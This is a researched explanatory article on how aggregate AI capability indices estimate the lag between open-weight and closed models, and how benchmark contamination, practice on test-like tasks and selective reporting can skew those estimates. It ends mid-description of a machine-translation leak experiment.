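# How benchmark contamination and selective publication distort capability gaps in aggregate AI indices

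## What an aggregate capability index is and how a gap is read from it

An aggregate capability index summarizes an AI model's scores on many benchmarks as a single number. A benchmark is a scoring rule and a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions or a list of bugs to repair in real software. Analysts use these indices to rank models, follow progress over time and compare groups of models. They have most often compared open-weight models, whose parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service.

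A capability gap is the difference in index points between two models or two groups of models. Analysts often convert it into a lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. The lag between closed and open-weight models matters for policy because it indicates how soon after a closed model appears anyone will be able to download a comparable model, whose developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it.

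Contamination and selective publication can each make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Contamination means a model has been exposed to a benchmark's questions, answers or close variants before or during the test, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Selective publication means a developer makes public only some scores, model versions or models, for reasons related to how good they are. The size of the distortion depends partly on how the index combines its scores, and the main indices do this quite differently.

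Combining scores helps compare models that a single benchmark cannot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Hard benchmarks fail to separate weaker models. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was far better than its predecessor, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Two models are also directly comparable only if somebody has run both on the same test, which is often not the case.

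### A weighted average

The simplest remedy is to choose a set of benchmarks, run every model on all of them and average the results. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, does this in its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the components of version 5.0.1, which weights four categories equally.

| Category | Evaluation | Material | Weight |
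|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from simulated business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source code | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
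| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 scientific tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions from many disciplines | 10% |

Some of these need to be converted before they can be averaged. On AA-Briefcase, judges compare pairs of submissions to produce an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between zero and one, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5. It then freezes the value when it adds the model. AA-Omniscience contributes two components, accuracy with a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers) with a weight of 5 percent.

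A weighted average is easy to audit, since ten more percentage points on HLE-Diamond add exactly one point to the index at any level of ability. But individual questions carry very different weights. Solving one more of the 40 CritPt problems on every attempt adds a quarter of an index point, while one more right answer among HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions adds a hundredth of a point. Access to the questions also varies. AutomationBench-AA draws on a held-out set, which its makers keep from developers and the public, but Artificial Analysis marks GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond as not private.

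The index's main weakness for measuring a gap over time is that its components change. Artificial Analysis replaces benchmarks when they saturate, so version 5 scores are not on the same scale as version 4 scores.

### A logistic fit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the need for every model to take every test. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method behind it. They assume that each model has one ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The score to expect is

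expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, its argument is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. The curve flattens toward 100 percent when ability is far above difficulty, and toward zero when ability is far below it.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes only about 13 points. A model at ECI 140 should therefore score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 percent.

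A computer estimates these abilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C another, then A and C can be compared through B even though they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best one and estimates separately how noisy each benchmark is.

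This kind of fit does not determine the scale. Its predictions stay the same if ten is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. An ECI value therefore means nothing on its own, but a difference of 8 points is two fifths of the distance between those two models. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. This measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. If the correspondence still held, 8 points would be about a threefold difference in task length.

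The index's anchors set the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. If contamination had raised GPT-5's underlying score but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, each point would represent too large a difference in underlying score. Every other gap on the index would then be somewhat too small in points, and the fit would not reveal the error.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it uses the scores developers reported for their own models. It rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known faults in tests. For example, it lowers the ceiling for the first version of FrontierMath because about four in ten of its problems had errors. When a model has several settings, such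 as how long it reasons before answering, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark in the fit. A model is included only if it has at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information about ability.

This approach assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call false but adopt for simplicity. It works fairly well. Their predictions accounted on average for 71 percent of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the developers specialize. This complicates the study of contamination,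 because a model that had seen the answers to a benchmark would also beat its prediction there, and researchers cannot distinguish specialization from contamination by the size of the difference alone.

### One-parameter item response theory

The formula behind the ECI comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that allows examiners to compare students who sat different papers. In the usual application the unit is the single question, not the whole benchmark. The one-parameter form, also known as the Rasch model, gives each question a difficulty and nothing else:

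probability of a right answer = σ(ability − difficulty).

Without a slope, a gap of one unit in ability means that the stronger model's odds of a right answer are e (about 2.7) times the weaker model's on every question. Where the weaker model has a 50 percent chance, the stronger has 73 percent; on a harder question where the weaker has 12 percent, the stronger has 27 percent. For a given set of questions, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the number the model actually got, so an extra right answer on an easy question raises the estimate as much as one on a hard question. When questions have their own slopes, right answers on the steeper ones count for more.

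Artificial Analysis also publishes an index based on item response theory (IRT), the Progress Index v1. *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations and shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The index values run into the hundreds and are unrelated to ECI points.

### From points to months

A quick way to convert a gap from points into time is to divide it by the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months at that pace. This method assumes steady progress, but progress is often uneven. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the ECI. In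 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for its immediate successor, Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 8 points.

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI looked up dates instead of dividing. The analysis covers each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026.

1. For the day in question, find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those already released.
2. List the models that had successively held the overall record up to that day, with their release dates.
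3. Draw a bootstrap sample: pick scores at random from the full set of benchmark scores, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and refit the whole index. Repeat this many times. Each refit gives every model a slightly different ability.
4. Within each refit, compare the open-weight model with each former record holder. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits, count it as having plausibly caught up with that record holder.
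5. Find the latest date on which the record holder was still a model with which the open-weight model had caught up. The number of days since then is the lag for that day.

Suppose the best open-weight model beats January's record holder in 8 percent of the refits and February's in 3 percent. The open-weight model then counts as level with January's model, and the lag starts on the day February's model came out.

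The two models are compared within each refit. If a random draw includes many tests on which all recent models do well, both models' estimated abilities rise together and the difference between them barely changes. Their error margins can therefore overlap widely even when their order is fairly certain.

The lag averaged four months over the window. Epoch AI calculated the gap in points without such a test, by taking the difference between the overall record and the open-weight record on each date and averaging the results. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

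The 5 percent rule shortens the measured lag. Epoch AI also reports a stricter variant, in which the open-weight model's point estimate must be strictly higher than that of the closed model it is catching up with, and this raises the lag from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, had an ECI of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, had 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and by May 28 its lag was more than six months. Under the 5 percent rule, a deficit of less than two points may well fall within the noise, in which case the lag is measured from a later and stronger model.

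Both versions are valid, but they measure different things. The looser one gives the shortest lag consistent with the data. Noisier scores make it easier to count as having caught up, so uncertainty alone shortens this lag. Dividing the 8-point gap by the four-month lag would suggest that the frontier gains two points a month, which is too fast because only the lag includes an allowance for noise.

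Epoch AI gives two reasons why the estimate may understate the true gap. First, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers do more hill-climbing on public ones, repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on a known test. Second, the index covers only models with enough public scores, and the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

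In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3) and put the gap at 7 points (interval 0 to 14). It said the gap probably looked larger than it was, because several new open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did not yet have enough scores to enter the index. The May 2026 data partly support this. They include an open-weight model from July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 145.8, which is above the 142.2 of the older DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version). But gpt-oss-120b is at 140.8, below DeepSeek-R1, so including it would not have narrowed the gap. Missing scores can make the gap look too large if they belong to the best open-weight models, or too small if they belong to the best closed models.

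The change from 3.5 months to four does not show that the gap widened. The newer figure lies well inside the older interval, and the methods differ. In 2025 Epoch AI drew one line through the open-weight records and another through the overall records, then averaged the horizontal distance between them. The gap also varied widely around that average. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, so the gap was zero, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

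Index values from different dates are even harder to compare, because Epoch AI refits the index whenever new benchmark scores arrive. In the October 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 at its highest setting, almost 6 points below GPT-5. In the May 2026 data, which pool each model's settings and include many more benchmark scores, o3 scored 147.3, less than 3 points below GPT-5, although neither model had changed. A 3-point revision between fits is large compared with a gap of 7 or 8 points.

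### The latest figures

The most recent estimate for models in general, in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index because the Intelligence Index's evaluations change between versions. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

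Raschka counts from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score, with no allowance for noise. His 93 days are therefore more comparable to Epoch AI's strict estimate of six months than to its four-month estimate, although the indices and periods differ. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI averages the lag over such a cycle, while Raschka reports it for a single day. Claude Fable 5.2's score does not affect the 93 days, which run from the release of Claude Fable 5.1. When a leading model pulls further ahead, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag does not change.

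The lag can be longer in particular fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This index, the Cyber ECI, includes security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of slightly older models, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Some of the spread between three and seven months must come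 from the choice of field, index and counting rule, rather than from contamination or selective publication.

### How inflation changes the gap

Inflation is the part of a score above what the model would get on equivalent questions it had not met. In index points, each model's measured score is its true score plus its inflation. Subtract the follower's measured score from the leader's, and the result is

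measured gap = true gap + inflation of the leader − inflation of the follower.

If a closed model has a true score of 160 and an open-weight model has a true score of 150, the true gap is 10 points.

| Inflation of the leader | Inflation of the follower | Measured scores | Measured gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 161 and 154 | 7 | understated |
| 4 | 1 | 164 and 151 | 13 | overstated |
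| 3 | 3 | 163 and 153 | 10 | unchanged |

If the follower's inflation exceeds the leader's by more than the true gap, the order reverses. For example, if the leader's score were inflated by 1 point and the open-weight model's by 12, the open-weight model would appear to lead, 162 to 161.

The same rule applies to the lag, except that the relevant inflation on the leading side is that of the earlier closed model whose score the follower has now matched, not that of today's leader. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month, so that a true gap of 10 points is a lag of five months. If the open-weight model has 4 points of inflation and the earlier closed models had 1, the measured lag is three and a half months. If developers of closed models had once inflated their scores heavily and since stopped, the gap in points would reflect the cleaner scores of today's leader, but the lag would still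 reflect the inflated scores of its predecessors.

Score inflation distorts the gap between two models only by the difference in their inflation. If an open-weight model's score is inflated by 4 points and a closed model's by 6, a true 10-point lead for the closed model appears as 12. Proof that the open-weight model trained on test questions therefore does not by itself show that the gap is understated.

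## What counts as contamination

Researchers agree that a model should not train on a benchmark's questions and answers, but they disagree about how closely its other training material may resemble the test. The narrowest concept is train-test overlap, which *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines as the extent to which a model trains on the data it is tested on. The paper found that most models have no public overlap figures. Some developers check for more than this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. The widest definition would include any practice on the same type of task.

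The table starts with the material closest to the test. Answers found online come last because they involve no training at all.

| Material | Example | Common way in |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions with answers | A public test file with its answer key | Web pages and code repositories in pretraining; test problems mixed into reinforcement learning |
| Exact questions without answers | A web page that quotes an exam question | Web pages in pretraining; prompts that developers collect from users |
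| Reworded or translated questions | The same puzzle in other words or in French | Forum posts and translations; a model that paraphrases training data |
| Equivalent questions with the same solution | A new story around the same sorting problem | Exercise websites; problems that a model writes from benchmark examples |
| Source material | The textbook or codebase behind the questions | Books and code in pretraining |
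| Practice on the same type of task | Thousands of other multiple-choice questions | Exercises in pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| Answers found during the test | A posted solution that a web search turns up | Web access while the model works |

Developers train a model in stages, and benchmark material can enter at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, including whatever benchmark questions and source texts people have posted there. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that many influential fine-tuning datasets contain or draw on the training questions that accompany benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct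 answers. This requires many problems with checkable answers, which benchmarks readily provide.

Training data written by another model can also contain test material. A model that has memorized a benchmark may reproduce its questions, or variants of them, when a developer asks it to write exercises. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, notes that datasets derived from a benchmark can contaminate a model even if they don't match any test question word for word.

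Training on test questions without their answers used to look fairly harmless. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) compared text classifiers pretrained on unlabeled test texts with classifiers pretrained on other texts from the same task. Across 25 tasks, seeing the test texts made no consistent difference to the scores. But reinforcement learning can now improve a model on questions without supplied answers, by rewarding the answer it gives most often, so whether the answers were in the training data matters less than it did in deciding what counts as contamination.

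A model with web access can find a published answer during a test. Evaluators search its transcripts for such lookups and either count the affected answers as wrong or rerun the questions with the source pages blocked.

### Reworded and equivalent questions

Soft contamination is exposure to reworded or equivalent questions. The most detailed study of it is *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with a different method and different variable names.

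The study used Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data are public. The search for duplicates had three steps.

1. Convert the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts are similar in meaning. The researchers did this for all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total.
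2. For each test question, find the 0.1 percent of training items with the most similar embeddings. From these, take either the 100 closest or a random 100, separately in each of five training datasets.
3. Ask a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each pair is a duplicate, and have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro recheck the pairs it flags.

Results differed greatly between the four benchmarks. Every question in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9 percent of the questions from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and easier problems were more likely to have one. The researchers found no duplicates of questions in MuSR, a set of machine-generated murder mysteries.

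Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test for ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had published a ZebraLogic score and has since corrected the error. The score had risen from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely cause. Some of the rise may have been real improvement, since the score had also risen from 18 to 28.4 percent in the previous stage, where they found no copies.

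Developers filter their training data mostly by looking for shared strings of text. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates in the study.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. It is less certain that the CodeForces count is a lower bound than that the MBPP count is. A test question counts as duplicated if even one of a hundred or more candidates passes, so a small rate of false alarms could inflate the count. When the researchers labeled 190 pairs by hand, they found that the first judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. At that rate, it would almost always accept at least one of a hundred non-duplicates, though the second judge should have removed many of these errors. Counting only questions whose single closest match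 was a duplicate gives a more cautious figure of 28.4 percent for CodeForces and still about 90 percent for MBPP.

To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. For each benchmark, they also tested it on a related one as a control: another set of detective stories for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic and a second set of Python tasks for MBPP. The table shows the main results as percentages of correct answers.

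| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same logic, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
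| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both seen and unseen questions, whether it had trained on copies or on rewritten stories. Memorizing answers cannot explain this, so the model must have learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow generalization if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

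The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control for MuSR, so a modest improvement in reading detective stories might not have shown up there. Science questions are a poor control for logic puzzles. On MBPP, whose control was most similar to the benchmark, training on duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, so the model seems to have become better at Python generally. Fine-tuning on items that resembled the test questions without duplicating them did not help, so similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains. But part of the MuSR gain may come from imitating Claude's reasoning, since a better teacher model produced larger gains.

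A further experiment used less contamination. In the MBPP search, 40 percent of a random sample from the closest 0.1 percent of items were duplicates, which implies about 4 duplicates of each test question per 10,000 training items. The researchers applied that rate to MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on unseen questions than a version trained only on the ordinary examples. The difference was 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B, both from Alibaba.

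These doses are realistic for beginners' programming tasks, which are common on the web, but probably too high for murder mysteries, for which the researchers found no natural duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse on unseen questions, falling from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth passes. The study shows that a few percent of duplicates in the fine-tuning data can raise a score by around ten points, but not how many duplicates the leading models were trained on, or whether closed models were trained on more of them than open-weight models.

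### Practice on the type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a wider influence, which they call training on the test task. It means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating, but argue that it makes comparisons misleading because one model may beat another simply because it had more of this training.

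They tested 56 base models, which had been through pretraining but not fine-tuning, on two benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Then they fitted the equation

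accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the level of log C below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They adjusted for this by giving every model the same practice before the test, fine-tuning all 56 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, and θ became small and no longer statistically significant. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved 21.

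Two further experiments support the researchers' explanation. When they fine-tuned only some of the older models on the practice material, those models gained about as large an advantage as the newer models had shown. The second experiment tested whether the newer models' advantage came from practice or from leaked questions. The newer models had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that score a model by which answer it rates most likely to continue the question. They did better than the older models when the same questions came with four listed options, as in MMLU, and their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the options were no longer listed. The newer models had apparently become better at choosing from a list, since some of their advantage should have remained if they had memorized the MMLU answers.

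Some of the advantage is still real. Skill at picking a lettered option has little use outside tests, but GSM8K is supposed to measure skill at mathematics problems, and a model that has acquired that skill through practice can solve more of them. The adjustment removes the reason to infer that the newer models were better learners or would be better at other tasks.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks. After this equal practice, the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. A single underlying factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent. An aggregate index relies on the assumption that one number can describe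 a model, and unequal practice appears to be one reason this assumption fails.

The result depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They also note that the practice set for MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, although MMLU tests knowledge.

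Their alternative needs no separate practice set. The model first learns the answer format through reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. It then attempts each of the benchmark's own questions many times and is rewarded when its answer matches its most common answer to that question. This deliberately exposes the model to the exact questions without their answers. To check whether the models were only adapting to those particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

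Several models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning by other researchers lost most of their lead under this treatment. On MATH500, a small Llama model scored 0.6 percent and its fine-tuned version 50 percent. After equal practice they scored 40.5 and 46.3 percent, shrinking the lead from 49 points to 6. The original model could evidently do much of the mathematics, but not in the form the test required. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage. The method does not suit programming tasks, because two correct programs rarely look alike, which makes a majority vote a poor guide to correctness.

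None of this work settles how much practice contributes to the gap between open-weight and closed models. The adjustment requires fine-tuning, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt observe that some commercial providers do not easily allow it. The models in these studies were also far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Hard cases

Cursor, which makes programming software, trained the model Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. It said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, its own test of coding agents, though the exact impact was unclear. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor left the score out of the announcement, removed the data for future models and began a larger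 update of the benchmark.

The codebase is source material, but it may also have contained answers to CursorBench tasks, some of which presumably involve changes to Cursor's own code. A snapshot taken before such a change would have helped the model navigate the files, while a later one could have included the finished solution. Cursor gives no dates, so readers can't tell which kind was used.

Removing the snapshot also leaves another advantage in place. Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens (word fragments) of Cursor data, including records of developers working with coding agents. This is practice on the kind of work that CursorBench samples, and other companies' models may have had much less of it. Cursor later reported that Grok 4.7 scored 48.6 percent on CursorBench 4.1. Even if no test material leaked into Grok 4.7, comparing it with a rival's model would partly measure access to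 Cursor's data. Cursor's customers might not mind, since the practice resembles their own work.

A model can be contaminated, meaning it has been exposed to benchmark material, without that exposure inflating its score. Suppose a model learns physics from a textbook, and a benchmark contains one of the book's problems. By a strict definition the model is contaminated, and if the book prints the solution, the model has seen both the exact question and its answer. If the benchmark has 200 questions, this one can add at most half a percentage point to the score. The exposure adds nothing if the model can also solve the problem with different numbers and a different setting, because it would have answered an equivalent question correctly anyway. Contamination becomes serious if the benchmark's makers took most of their questions from that book.

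A developer might save twenty versions of a model during training and release the one that scores highest on a benchmark, without ever training on that benchmark. This is hill-climbing rather than contamination because the model has not seen the questions, but information about the test still affects which version the developer releases. *BAITBENCH* counts such repeated use of the same test questions among the ways evaluation data can leak. The chosen version may be better, or it may have scored well by chance on those particular questions. Testing it on new questions of the same type would expose a chance result, but would not show whether a real improvement is limited to that type of question.

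Developers can make the same kind of choice much earlier, when they select training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data by comparing benchmark scores in extensive experiments. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The researchers ranked a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trained a simple classifier to recognize the top tenth. They then applied it to the whole collection and, by default, kept the highest-scoring tenth of the text. A search for leaked questions might find none in the selected text, even though it was chosen for its similarity to the benchmark.

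Practice can also become copying if the training tasks are too close to the test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from experience, gives them five training tasks and five test tasks in the same simulated business. The test tasks recombine rules that are spread across the training tasks. *GDPevo* cautions that if a training task demonstrates the whole test procedure, an improvement may reflect only reuse of a template. If the tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show whether the agent can learn.

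### Whether the score is still valid

Much of the disagreement is about what a benchmark score is for. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that developers may now aim to include all common tasks in the training data, which can make a model very useful even if it doesn't cope well with unfamiliar problems. They accept this aim as legitimate but want developers to state it openly, because a benchmark score would then no longer show how a model handles new kinds of problems. They also doubt that interpolating between familiar examples always works as well in practice as real generalization. Still, they regard the benchmark gains as partly shallow, not illusory.

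Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that evaluators should give every model practice before comparing them, rather than try to police practice, which they can rarely detect. They draw an analogy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt see a use for both kinds of score, since a direct test shows how a model performs as released and a test after equal practice shows what it could achieve once somebody adapts it.

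Findings conflict even for exact copies of test questions. Some studies found that leaked questions raise scores substantially, while others found almost no effect on models trained on very large amounts of data. *The Contamination Paradox* tries to reconcile these results by arguing that memorization depends on a model's size and on how much memorizing the test would reduce its training error. Showing that a test leaked therefore doesn't prove that a score is invalid.

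Training aimed at a particular test is a problem for an aggregate index, which is supposed to measure general capability, even when the model really has learned something. It is also hard to detect. The 20-point gain on MuSR showed almost no inflation when compared with equivalent questions the model had not seen, because scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. A held-out benchmark protects against copied questions, but developers who know what type of question it contains can still train for it, and scores on the private questions will not show that they did.

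## How leaked questions raise a score and move an index

The effect of a leak is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have had without the leak. Outsiders can't observe that difference for an already trained model. *LeakScale* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should treat exposure as an intervention, like a drug in a trial, and measure its effect on the score instead of only searching for overlapping text. Its test items depend on private facts that a model cannot work out, so only exposure can explain a good score. Other experiments use ordinary benchmarks and compare models whose training differs mainly in whether it included the test.

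### Leaking a test on purpose

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on machine translation, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained on the same 325 billion tokens. They first searched the training data for the test sentences and dropped from the test the roughly 10 percent that had already leaked. They then trained a clean baseline at each size. To make a contaminated version, they resumed training from a copy of the baseline saved partway through training, with test sentences mixed into the data. They did this at each size for 42 combinations of the following conditions.

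- The leaked text was the source sentence alone, the reference translation alone, or the two together in the format of the test.
- The model saw 1, 10 or 100 copies.
- The leak came 30, 60 or 90 percent of the way through training, or at random points between 30 and 90 percent.

The leaked test came from a 2023 translation competition and covered ten language pairs. Sentences from the 2024 competition served as a clean test. The main measure was BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

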